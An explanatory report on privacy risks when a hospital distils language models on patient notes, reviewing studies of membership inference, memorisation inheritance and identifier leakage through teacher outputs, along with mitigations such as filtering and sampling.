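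Some evidence suggests that membership is also detectable in modern language models. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass on reasoning written by one of two teachers. Their strongest test separated training texts from other texts with an AUROC of about 0.98 when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and 0.85 when it was Gemini 2.0 Flash. A simple test based on loss scored only 0.55 and 0.70, respectively.

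However, the texts outside the training set were the other teacher's answers to the same problems, so a high score may partly reflect the teacher's style rather than the individual text. The gap between the two tests still matters because a hospital that ran only the simple one could wrongly conclude that its student reveals almost nothing.

### What web pages can't show about patient notes

The Pythia student mostly memorised predictable text, so it may be less likely to memorise names and telephone numbers, which are hard to predict. The risk may be higher with hospital notes because they repeat a great deal, whereas the web collection contained no duplicate passages, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Ronaghi and colleagues point out that doctors often copy text from an earlier note into a new one, so a model may see the same details about a patient many times. When they prompted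 their medical model with a patient's appointment details, each output contained text from an average of 2.8 different notes about that patient.

A model can memorise even unpredictable details if they are repeated often enough. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) planted five strings containing details such as names, addresses and dates of birth in a set of training notes, 100 times each. A model trained on these notes without a formal privacy guarantee reproduced three of the five strings in the artificial notes it wrote. Few patients' details would appear 100 times in the hospital's sample, so this shows that such leaks are possible but not how common they would be.

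The hospital can reduce repetition by choosing one note per patient. Suppose its million notes cover about 71,000 patients with 14 notes each. A random sample of 10,000 notes would include about 1,200 from patients who appear more than once. Replacing the extra notes with notes from other patients would have almost no downside, but some repetition could remain because a single note can contain text copied from earlier ones.

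Exact 50-token matches can also miss a medical record number, which is only a few tokens long, if the student gets the words around it wrong. They can also miss a reworded diagnosis, so Ronaghi and colleagues counted disclosures in any wording. By that measure, their model's outputs separated patients who had had an abortion from those who hadn't at an AUROC of 0.91, higher than for HIV. Their model was not distilled, and none of the distillation experiments above used patient notes, so it is unknown how much distillation would reduce such leaks.

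### Identifiers in the teacher's own writing

A summary or explanation written by the teacher can identify a patient, while a label such as "urgent" does not. The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's text, including any patient names in it. Developers often train students on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, and that reasoning can also contain identifiers.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested how often models' reasoning contains personal data. They gave models invented personal profiles, with details such as name, age and health conditions, and asked whether a particular detail should be shared in a given situation. They told the models to replace personal details in their reasoning with placeholders such as "<name>". Across eight reasoning models, the share of reasoning texts that still contained personal data ranged from 19% to 78%. Even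 the most compliant model, DeepSeek-R1, used a placeholder in only about 5% of its texts.

Green and colleagues examined a sample of the leaks by hand and found that in about three-quarters of them, the model had recalled the detail it was asked about. For example, a model asked about someone's age would begin by stating the age. Making the models reason for longer put more personal data in their reasoning, but their final answers revealed less.

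Records about other people leak in the same way. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) found that 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, revealed protected data only in the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

Both studies measured what models write in use, and neither trained a student on that output. But if a hospital saved such reasoning as training text, it would probably teach its student to write the identifiers.

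Summaries have the same problem. In *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) inserted invented personal details into de-identified hospital records and refugee court cases, then asked models for summaries that left those details out. The models often included some anyway. On a set of 74 hospital records that doctors had also summarised, GPT-4o leaked no names or dates but 12% of locations, while DeepSeek-Chat leaked 2% of names. Of the details tested, the doctors' summaries revealed only the patient's gender, and only occasionally. If 2% of 10,000 summaries kept the patient's name, the hospital's student would train on 200 of them.

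### Filtering the teacher's text

If the student only needs to sort notes, the hospital should save the label and discard the rest of the teacher's output. Removing identifiers from the notes before the teacher processes them also helps, because the teacher can't copy a name that isn't in its input. De-identification software misses some identifiers, though, so the hospital should separately check any text it keeps.

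Hughes and colleagues compared several ways of prompting models to summarize documents, and asking the model to remove personal details after it had written the summary seemed to work best. With this method, DeepSeek-Chat left about 2% of the private words from the original document in its summaries. Models leaked more when asked to work step by step, and closed models also leaked more when shown examples of good summaries.

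Cleaning can also leak personal details. In one case, DeepSeek-Chat listed the details it had removed, including the person's name and age. The hospital should therefore delete any commentary the model adds before or after the summary.

Reasoning is harder to clean without affecting the answer. When Green and colleagues replaced personal details in the reasoning before the model gave its answer, the models' score for sharing the right information fell by about 8 points on average, and their privacy score rose by only about 3. The hospital can avoid making the teacher's answers worse by cleaning the reasoning after the teacher has answered. A student might learn less from the cleaned reasoning, so the hospital would have to test for this.

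The hospital also has an advantage over general-purpose detection software because it knows who each note is about. It can search each summary for that patient's name, date of birth, address and record number, in all the usual formats. This search won't find relatives or other people mentioned in the note, so the hospital still needs a general detector, although detectors miss things too. GPT-4o and Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used detection tool, both failed to flag pronouns that revealed a patient's gender. Gender alone is rarely a problem, but it can help identify someone when combined with an age and a rare disease.

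A student trained on cleaned teacher summaries should also better protect patients whose records it summarises later than one trained on raw output. After Hughes and colleagues trained open-weight models on anonymised summaries, the models included fewer personal details in their summaries of new records.

The notes that the student receives as input still contain identifiers. Training software can compute the loss on the teacher's summary alone or on the note as well. If the loss includes the note, the student learns to predict the patient's details directly, even if the summary omits them. The hospital should therefore compute the loss only on the summary.

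Staff should then read a random sample of what remains. If they check 300 summaries and find no identifiers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 summaries.

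## Showing the confidential material only to the teacher

The hospital could give the full notes only to the teacher, as privileged information, and have the student work from short case descriptions. If the teacher is hosted, the provider still receives the notes, so this design can only reduce what leaks through the student. It probably makes the student less likely to repeat a note word for word, but a well-equipped tester can still often tell which records the hospital used.

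### How the teacher corrects the student

Suppose a description concerns a 54-year-old woman who went home after pneumonia. Her full note adds that a blood test from her last day in hospital later showed a dangerous infection. On-policy distillation with privileged information would handle her case in four steps:

1. The student receives the description and writes its own answer, such as a short explanation that ends with "urgent" or "routine".
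2. The teacher receives the description, the full note and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at each token of the answer it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The training software compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student to bring the two closer.
4. The adjusted student answers the next case, and the process repeats.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for maths problems, with a worked solution as the privileged information. The teacher is the same model as the student but has a longer prompt, and the paper calls this method on-policy self-distillation. The teacher can also be a larger model.

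The student writes the answers because, once in use, it will have to continue from its own mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a fixed example answer doesn't show the student how to continue after a mistake that isn't in the example. Here, the teacher scores whatever the student wrote.

The full loss averages the token-by-token comparison over each answer and over all cases:

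$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x, r, \hat{y}_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

As before, $x$ is the description, $r$ is the full note, $\hat{y}$ is the student's answer, and $q$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's distributions. When these distributions are compared, the note appears only in $q$.

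The confidential material can still have a large influence on the student. Suppose the student has written "Follow-up for this patient is" and gives "urgent" 40% and "routine" 60%. A teacher with only the description might give each word 50%, for a loss of 0.02. A teacher that also has the note might give "urgent" 95%, for a loss of 0.70. Training changes the student's raw score for each word in proportion to $q - p_\theta$, which for "urgent" is 0.55 with the note and 0.10 without it. Most of what the student learns from this case therefore comes from the blood result, even though the student never receives it.

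### What passes through the teacher's probabilities

It is reasonable to expect that a student won't repeat a note's exact wording if it never receives the note and the loss doesn't reward it for reproducing the text. This argument is weaker for the facts in the note, because researchers developed these methods to transfer them. Song and Zheng call the teacher's extra material "privileged" because the student won't normally have it in use, not because it is secret. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe their aim as compressing that material into the student's parameters.

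*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well facts transfer from teacher to student. The facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after a 7-billion-parameter model's training data ended. The teacher received an article and a worked answer to a question about it, while the student received only the question. The student answered none of the test questions correctly before training, but afterwards it got every detail right in 89% of its answers. Ordinary training on the same kind of questions and answers reached only 80%, so withholding the answers from the student did not stop it from learning the facts.

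A patient's details would probably transfer less reliably. Shenfeld and colleagues asked for 100 questions about each article and typically went through the data four times, whereas a hospital might use each note for a single question. But the experiment shows that a fact can reach the student even when only the teacher received it.

Their student also sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. *ViCuR* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, tracks a similar problem by counting how often students write the word "Hint", a sign that they are copying the format of the teacher's prompt. A hospital could search its student's answers for phrases such as "according to the note". This search would find copied wording but could miss facts the student had learned.

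Some training methods weaken the separation further. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) uses one set of parameters for both teacher and student, and its main method can train the model in both roles. A hospital that trained a model in both roles would release a model that had been trained with the notes in its input.

### Testing whether a record was used

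Lu and colleagues tested whether this kind of training reveals which records went into it. They trained five small models separately on maths, medical questions and programming, producing fifteen students. Each student received the question, while a larger teacher from the same model family received both the question and a reference answer. For each student, they tested 512 records from its training data and 512 that were not in it. The medical records were multiple-choice exam questions, not patient notes, and an explanation of the correct option served as the confidential annotation.

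A test based on the student's loss on the reference answer barely works, because training never directly pushes the student to reproduce that answer. On the medical version of Qwen3-1.7B, the test had an AUROC of 0.553. Averaging the loss over fresh answers from the student does no better, because the average mixes the record's effect with the effects of all the other training records and hides changes that affect only a few tokens.

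Lu and colleagues' test addresses both problems. The tester first trains eight reference models in the same way as the student, on similar records that exclude the one in question. The student then writes eight fresh answers, this time with the reference answer in its prompt. For each token of those answers, the tester computes the gap between the student's log-probability and the highest one among the reference models:

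$$d_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(\hat{y}_t\mid x,\hat{y}_{<t}) - \max_{1\le k\le 8}\,\log p_k(\hat{y}_t\mid x,\hat{y}_{<t})$$

A positive gap means that the student gives the token a higher probability than any of the eight reference models, which were trained without the record. The record's score is the average of all the gaps, after the negative ones are multiplied by 0.04. If the student gives a token 50% and the highest probability from a reference model is 25%, the gap adds 0.69 to the total. If the two probabilities are reversed, the gap subtracts only 0.03, so it takes 25 of these negative gaps to cancel one positive gap of the same original size.

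The evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. In one maths experiment, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap. About 83% of the tokens with the largest gaps came from records used in training, whereas tokens with negative gaps were split almost evenly between records used in training and records that were not.

The small weight on negative gaps corrects for leads that arise by chance, which are larger on texts where the models disagree more. Suppose the student has not trained on the record, and its log-probability and those of the eight reference models are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The positive gaps then average about $0.061\sigma$ per token and the negative ones about $1.485\sigma$. The ratio is 0.041, so a weight of 0.04 roughly cancels the chance leads. Including this weight raised the mean AUROC from 0.843 to 0.875.

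### How many members the test identified

Across the fifteen students, the mean AUROC of 0.875 compares with 0.614 for the strongest earlier test on each one. The results for the five medical students were:

| Medical student | Loss-based test (AUROC) | Strongest earlier test (AUROC) | New test (AUROC) | Members identified at 1% false positives | Text-only version (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
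| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.553 | 0.740 | 0.966 | 74% | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.552 | 0.649 | 0.848 | 45% | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.542 | 0.637 | 0.868 | 51% | 0.768 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.837 | 46% | 0.737 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.530 | 0.565 | 0.826 | 35% | 0.698 |

The 74% for Qwen3-1.7B is the highest of the fifteen results, and the lowest is 21%, for a maths student. Small training sets can't explain the medical results, because those students trained on 16,384 records, more than the hospital's 10,000, and went through them about four times.

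Much of the improvement comes from examining fresh answers. When Lu and colleagues applied the strongest earlier test to the same answers, its mean AUROC rose to 0.826. Earlier tests without specially trained reference models stayed between 0.47 and 0.61, so the tester needs both fresh answers and reference models.

Any such test can mislead if the members differ from the non-members in some way unrelated to training. Lu and colleagues checked for this in two further maths runs by replacing the student with a reference model that had trained on none of the tested records. The AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.53, which suggests that the test detects training. Among the defences they tried, only differentially private training brought the test close to chance.

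Hiding the student's probabilities reduces leakage, but not enough to prevent it. In the text-only version of the test, the tester gives the student the question and the beginning of a sampled answer, then checks whether the student's next token matches the answer. A match counts as evidence of membership if none of the reference models chooses that token. Across the fifteen students, AUROC ranged from 0.660 to 0.854, and the test identified 8% to 41% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

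This version of the test needed about 4,000 to 8,200 queries per record on average, depending on the student. Checking 10,000 notes would take at least 40 million queries, which a limit on queries could prevent. A limit would give less protection to a single patient whom the tester had singled out. The hospital could also refuse to let users supply the beginning of an answer, which this version relies on.

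### What the tester must have

In the main experiments, the tester has the whole record, including the annotation, but uses the annotation only to prompt the fresh answers, not for scoring. When Lu and colleagues left it out of the prompt for one maths student, AUROC fell only from 0.916 to 0.880. A tester who had a patient's case description but not the confidential note might therefore do almost as well.

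The tester also needs to know the student's starting model, the teacher and the training settings. A hospital that published its student model with a research paper would probably reveal most of these details. Keeping them private would help against strangers but not against former staff.

Training the reference models requires similar data, but not an exact match. AUROC for the five maths students was 0.72 to 0.88 with reference models trained on a different collection of maths problems, and 0.83 to 0.93 with models trained on the original collection. Another hospital's discharge notes might serve the same purpose. Even with one reference model, AUROC was 0.61 to 0.91, depending on the student.

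Li and Wang (2026) show in *OP-Print* how much harder the task is without reference models. They studied on-policy self-distillation on maths problems, with 500 members and 500 non-members. Their test runs the finished model on the same answer with and without the reference solution in its prompt. If the model trained on that problem, adding the solution should change its probabilities less, because the model has already learned from that solution. AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.61, and at most 0.575 for a version of the test that used only text. Earlier tests were close to chance.

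Self-distillation seems to leak less, which explains part of the difference. When Lu and colleagues applied their own test to a self-distilled Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC was 0.70 after 100 training steps, compared with 0.88 for a student with a larger teacher. Li and Wang's best result for the same model, on problems from the same collection, was 0.59. The training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but Li and Wang's test, which takes less compute, seems to miss part of the leak.

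Lu and colleagues' students wrote explanations, solutions and programs, which gave the test hundreds of tokens to compare. If the hospital's student writes only "urgent" or "routine", the tester has a single word to compare, and the test would probably be much weaker. Real patient notes, however, could make the test stronger. A strong teacher can already predict much of a medical exam explanation but not a patient's blood result, so a real note might change its probabilities more.

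A high score means that a record was probably in the training set, but it does not reveal the contents of a note the tester has never read. A tester might try several possible diagnoses for the same description and see which one scores highest, but Lu and colleagues tested only complete, correct records.

### Comparing the student before and after training

To test whether a given prompt was part of on-policy distillation, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Alignment*, measure whether the student moved closer to the teacher on that prompt. Their method needs neither the annotation nor any reference models.

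The auditor has the original student write ten answers to the prompt. At each token, the auditor measures how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's before distillation, and how far they are afterwards. The average reduction is the Teacher Alignment Gain:

$$\text{gain}(x) = \text{average over tokens of}\;\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{after}}\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

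To see why members should gain more, let $g_x$ be the gradient for prompt $x$, the direction of change in the student's parameters that most quickly increases its distance from the teacher on that prompt. Training moves against the average gradient of the $n$ training prompts. For a small first step of size $\eta$, the progress on prompt $x$ is approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[x \text{ was used}]\;\|g_x\|^2 + \sum_{x' \neq x}\langle g_x, g_{x'}\rangle\Big)$$

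where the sum covers the other training prompts. The term $\|g_x\|^2$ is the prompt's own contribution. It is never negative, and it is present only if the prompt was used. The sum is the side effect of training on everything else, which members and non-members both receive.

The formula also implies that the audit should fail when the prompts all teach nearly the same lesson, because the side effect is then much larger than the prompt's own contribution. Yang and colleagues found that their audit was close to chance on the task whose prompts generalised most strongly to one another, which was apparently simple addition. By the same reasoning, a hospital's many similar pneumonia cases might be hard to tell apart, while a patient with an unusual illness would be easier to identify.

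The full audit combines this alignment gain with four other measurements, including how far the student changed in any direction. On maths problems, the audit had an AUROC between 0.791 and 0.941 across three model families. With access to all the teacher's probabilities, it identified 21% to 47% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The teacher's ten most likely tokens were usually enough, and a substitute teacher from the same family also worked, though less well. For one student, adding the alignment gain raised AUROC from 0.772 to 0.879, the largest improvement from any single addition.

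The main obstacle for an outsider is getting a list of prompts known to be members and prompts known not to be. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 of each to train the audit's final classifier. The hospital has such a list, and a former employee might, but a stranger normally wouldn't.

| | Lu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Li and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the record needed | Question and reference answer, though the question alone worked nearly as well in one case | Prompt only | Problem and reference solution; problem only for the text-only version |
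| Reference models | Eight, trained by the tester | None | None |
| Known members | None | 1,000, plus 1,000 known non-members | None |
| Access to the original student | Yes, as the starting point for the reference models | Yes | No |
| AUROC | 0.83–0.97 | 0.79–0.94 on maths | 0.55–0.61 |

### Whether the confidential note causes the leak

The teacher had the reference answer in all fifteen of Lu and colleagues' main experiments, so their results can't separate the trace left by the annotation from the trace left by the question, which the student received directly. Yang and colleagues detected membership about as well with a teacher that had no privileged information. Together, the two studies indicate that using a record in on-policy distillation can be enough to reveal it, even if the teacher receives nothing confidential.

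Giving the notes only to the teacher removes the most direct way for the student to learn passages from them and repeat them. It does little to stop someone from learning which patients were in the training set, because the student still trains on a description of every case. If the hospital is worried about that, sampling patients from all discharges would help more, because inclusion would then reveal little about a patient.

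We still don't know how much the notes add to the leak. One way to find out would be to train two students on the same descriptions, using teachers that differ only in whether they receive the notes, and run Lu and colleagues' test on both students.

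## Training the student on other data, with a teacher trained on the records

The hospital could also train an in-house teacher on its notes and have it label published case reports, so that the student trains only on the labeled reports. No provider would receive a note, and no outsider could query the teacher. The remaining risk is that the labels carry information about individual patients into the student. In experiments, students trained this way leaked much less than their teachers on average, but some records got almost no protection.

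### Why a student that never receives the records should leak less

*Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2019) proposed distillation on its own as a defence against membership inference. Membership tests typically look for unusually low loss on training records, which a student can't develop directly if it never trains on the private records. The teacher can train without privacy measures, so its labels stay accurate.

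They trained an unprotected teacher on the private records, used it to produce soft labels for a separate transfer set, and trained a student of the same size on those labels. They drew the transfer set from the same source as the private records, reasoning that an organisation such as a bank has plenty of unlabelled data.

They also worked out which inputs are safest to label. Compare two teachers, one trained with a particular record and one without it. Under some simplifying assumptions about training, the record's exposure through the student is at most proportional to

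$$\sum_{x}\Big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{with}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{without}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\Big|$$

where the sum covers every input $x$ in the transfer set. An input adds nothing to the sum if both teachers give it the same probabilities. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore recommend inputs that the teacher classifies with confidence, because a single record is unlikely to change such an answer.

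On a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the student classified 65.3% of test images correctly, and the membership attack was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A rival defence that held the attack to the same accuracy produced a model that classified only 33.6% correctly. The method was a large improvement for its time, but 53.7% is an average. An attack that was always right about 7.4% of records and guessed about the rest would score the same.

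### A ceiling on what the student can reveal

The case for this arrangement has a firm mathematical basis in the data-processing inequality. Information about the notes $D$ can reach the student $S$ only through the teacher $T$ and then the labels $L$, so

$$I(D;S)\;\le\;I(D;L)\;\le\;I(D;T)$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each step in the chain can lose information about the notes but can't add any. Anyone with the teacher could label the same case reports and train the student themselves, so they can't learn more about the notes from the student than from the teacher.

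The inequality holds only if nothing else that goes into the student depends on the notes. If staff picked case reports because they resembled particular patients, or if a report described one of the hospital's own patients, information about those patients could reach the student without passing through the teacher.

The inequality also doesn't indicate how far below the upper bound a student's leakage will be. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would leak just as much. To find out how much students leak in practice, researchers have to attack trained student models.

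### Testing one record at a time

Jagielski and colleagues did this with the likelihood-ratio test, which Carlini and colleagues had developed for ordinary models. The tester notes the raw score $s$ that each reference model gives to the record's correct label, then fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the rest. For the model under attack, the evidence of membership is the ratio

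$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose the score for a patient's note averages 6 in models trained with it and 4 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 5.5 from the model under attack is about 2.7 times as likely if that model was trained with the note as if it was trained without it.

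To test a student, the tester can train reference teachers and apply their averages directly to the student. A stronger version distils each reference teacher into a reference student and uses the reference students' averages instead. This version requires the transfer set, which an attacker could probably obtain if the hospital used published case reports.

The experiments covered photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and Texas hospital stays. Distillation reduced average attack accuracy and the share of training records identified at low false-positive rates. But for 5% of records, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the photographs, 5 on the shopping records and 4 on the hospital stays. If an attacker using the teacher could correctly judge whether a patient's record was in the training data 90% of the time, a 4-point drop would still leave the attacker correct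 86% of the time.

Jagielski and colleagues say that a large fraction of the records got almost no benefit, which seems a strong way to describe 5%. Some small drops are also harmless, because an attack that starts near 50% has little room to fall. More worryingly, the records most exposed in the teacher tended to remain the most exposed in the student. Earlier work found that such records are usually outliers, so in a hospital they would probably belong to patients with unusual notes.

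### How labels for other photographs revealed a parrot

One photograph in the teacher's training data showed a red parrot, labelled "bird". Jagielski and colleagues could judge with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on it, using only predictions for ten other photographs. Two of the ten showed birds, and the other eight showed different things with a similar red colour. A teacher that had trained on the parrot gave these a different score for "bird" than one that had not, and the judgement was based on this difference.

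To find the ten photographs, the researchers compared reference teachers trained with and without the parrot. For each photograph in the transfer set, they measured how much the average score for "bird" differed between the two groups. They kept the ten photographs with the largest differences and multiplied the likelihood ratios:

$$\Lambda_{\text{parrot}} = \prod_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\mathcal{N}(s_i;\,\mu_{\text{in},i},\sigma^2_{\text{in},i})}{\mathcal{N}(s_i;\,\mu_{\text{out},i},\sigma^2_{\text{out},i})}$$

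Multiplying the ratios lets weak evidence accumulate. If each of ten photographs made membership only 10% more likely relative to non-membership, the combined ratio would be $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$, which would raise a 50% probability of membership to 72%.

Something similar could happen with notes. Suppose one patient nearly died after an ordinary insect bite. A teacher trained on her note might assign "urgent" a slightly higher probability for every case report that mentions an insect bite, and the student would learn to do the same.

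The parrot is an unusually clear example. Across all the photographs, this indirect attack identified only 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which is ten times better than chance. It also needed 4,000 reference models. Attacking the finished student worked better, even though the labels must contain at least as much information about the records as the student does. The data-processing inequality limits the best possible attack, and known attacks may fall well short of that limit.

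### Near-duplicates and planted records

Jagielski and colleagues had removed 5,275 duplicates from the photographs before these tests. When they put the duplicates back, some photographs in the transfer set closely matched ones that the teacher had trained on, and the attack became more successful on those.

The hospital could easily make this mistake, because doctors publish case reports about their own unusual patients. It should leave out reports by its own staff and search the rest for close matches with its notes.

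An attacker who can add data to the teacher's training set can make a chosen record easier to detect. The researchers tested this by planting mislabeled examples. The targeted records became more exposed in the teacher, and their exposure through the teacher's labels rose correspondingly, so distillation neither blocked the attack nor made it worse.

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead plant copies of a target in the transfer set. This would not require write access to the hospital's archive, which few outsiders have. Someone who already had a patient's note might post a disguised version online and hope that the hospital collected it as a case report. The researchers did not test this attack directly, though the result for near-duplicates suggests that it would work.

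### Results for language models

*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* tested six distillation methods with seven membership tests. The researchers took 11,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks and split them in half. They trained teachers from three model families (GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA) on one half and distilled students on the other.

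The teachers leaked heavily, with the best test on each reaching an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. The highest AUROC on the students ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method.

The study also reports that one of the strongest tests scored, on average, 69% as high on the largest GPT-2 student as on its teacher, and 71% as high for OPT. These percentages make the students look worse than they are, because random guessing already scores 0.5. A student that leaked nothing would still reach 51% of the GPT-2 teacher's score. A fairer comparison subtracts chance from both:

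$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{student}}-0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{teacher}}-0.5} = \frac{0.678-0.5}{0.982-0.5} \approx 0.37$$

| | GPT-2 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Student's AUROC as a share of the teacher's | 69% | 71% |
| The same share after subtracting chance | 37% | 40% |
| Members identified in the teacher at 1% false positives, average of seven tests | 18% | 37% |
| Members identified in the students at 1% false positives, on average | 1.6% | 1.8% |

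By the last measure, on which guessing would identify 1% of members, distillation removed most of the leak. Stronger attacks might identify more members. The tests used ready-made reference models, whereas Lu and colleagues' attacks worked far better, though in a different arrangement, with reference models they had trained in the same way as the student. On the other hand, each teacher was trained on only 5,500 records and had clearly memorised a lot about them. A teacher trained on a million notes might memorise less about each.

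Several choices affected the leak:

- **Student size.** The average AUROC was 0.610 for the largest GPT-2 student and 0.576 for the smallest. The smallest also performed worse, at 78% of the teacher's quality compared with 86%.
- **Loss function.** The usual KL loss leaked most and reverse KL least, which fits Singh's finding that reverse KL students memorised the least text.
- **Text written by the student.** Training only on the student's own answers, instead of the public ones, raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76 for a GPT-2 student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for an OPT student. This is a drawback of on-policy distillation.
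- **Text written by the teacher.** For OPT, students trained on the teacher's text had about two-thirds more members identified at 1% false positives than students from the other methods.

The last result probably occurs because a teacher sometimes repeats its training data, which the student then trains on. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted an open model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it often wrote questions and answers nearly identical to ones in its training data. They conclude that distillation can amount to training indirectly on the teacher's original data.

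A search for exact or nearly exact copies would miss much of this. In one example, the model reproduced a maths question with different answer options. A character-by-character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, but a comparison of meaning gave 0.99. They estimate that text matching undercounts such cases by at least a factor of ten. If the hospital's teacher wrote summaries or made-up notes for the student, staff would need to check them for patients' stories as well as for copied sentences.

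### What the 11.35% memorisation figure means

In the Databricks experiment, students memorise 11.35% of the samples that their teacher memorises, according to the paper's introduction. This suggests that the student can recite about one in nine of the passages that the teacher can.

According to the results section, however, the researchers counted how many of up to 32 tokens each model reproduced from a sample, and 11.35% is the share of samples for which the student and teacher had the same count. That share would include a sample on which both models reproduced five tokens but exclude one on which the teacher reproduced all 32 and the student 31, even though the second is a much more serious leak.

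The paper's formal definition is stricter, since it requires both models to produce the rest of the record when given its beginning. The 11.35% figure doesn't measure this, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the hospital's notes a student could repeat. The study also doesn't report how many tokens a model with no exposure to the private data would get right, which matters because any model can complete a common phrase.

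### Soft labels can carry facts that follow no pattern

Hinton and colleagues' student recognised the digit 3 without being trained on any examples of it, but a digit is a general pattern. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) tested whether soft labels can also carry individual facts. Behrens and Zdeborová had a GPT-2 teacher memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 labels. The label couldn't be worked out from the numbers, so a model could only know it from the training data.

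They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested them on the others. Students that received 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly labeled 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively. Guessing would have been right 0.1% of the time.

A simpler model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher computes a score by multiplying each of $d$ input numbers by a weight and adding the results, and that a positive score means "urgent". Each exact score gives the student one equation about the weights, so $d$ independent equations are enough to solve for them. Such a teacher can memorise almost $2d$ random labels. With $d = 1{,}600$, it could memorise 2,400 records. If the student receives the scores for 80% of these, it has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns, so it can recover the teacher's weights exactly and label the other 480 records correctly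 too.

This calculation would work with any 1,600 sufficiently varied inputs, not just private records, which suggests that public case reports could also carry memorised facts. Behrens and Zdeborová did not test this, because they always trained their students on part of the teacher's own data. Their data was also synthetic, and the students had the same design as the teacher, which makes copying easier.

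The result suggests that leaving the HIV clinic's patients out of the transfer set might not protect them. If the hospital had trained its teacher on their notes, the student might still learn something about them, and someone who had most of a patient's note could then ask the student for the missing diagnosis. To protect those patients, the hospital would have to leave them out of the teacher's training data too.

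Some of the hidden information seems to be in the small probabilities. In a separate test on small networks that had memorised random data, setting the smallest values in each soft label to zero made students do worse on the examples they had never received. A hospital with many possible labels could therefore save only the probabilities of the most likely few.

### Translation models that memorise more after distillation

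In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found that distillation can increase memorisation. They trained large teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages, and had them translate the source sentences from those pairs. They then trained smaller students on the same source sentences, paired with the teacher's translations.

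The students reproduced the original human translations word for word 3.4% more often than models of the same size trained directly on those translations. It is stronger evidence of memorisation if a model can produce the same translation after reading no more than three-quarters of the source sentence. The share of reproduced translations that met this test was 57% higher for the students than for the directly trained models, though lower than for the teachers. One student, given only the words "Electrical industry in Dominican", added the name of a website from the missing part of the sentence.

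This seems to contradict Borkar and colleagues, whose students memorised less than half as much as directly trained models, but the tasks differ. A source sentence largely determines its translation, while a web page can continue in many ways after its opening. Some of the teacher's translations will therefore match the original translations simply because they are good. The translation students also received the original source sentences, so they were only partly separated from the teacher's data. A hospital would be in the same position if it gave its student real notes together with summaries written by a teacher trained on those notes.

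Dankers and Raunak identified translations that the teacher could produce only because it had trained on them. Reassuringly, the students did not reproduce these unusually often. Dankers and Raunak also tried briefly training the teacher on sentence pairs it already handled well, then having it write the translations. This lowered the stricter kind of memorisation in students by an average of 24%, but the result varied so much between languages that the benefit is uncertain.

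### Records that are linked to one another

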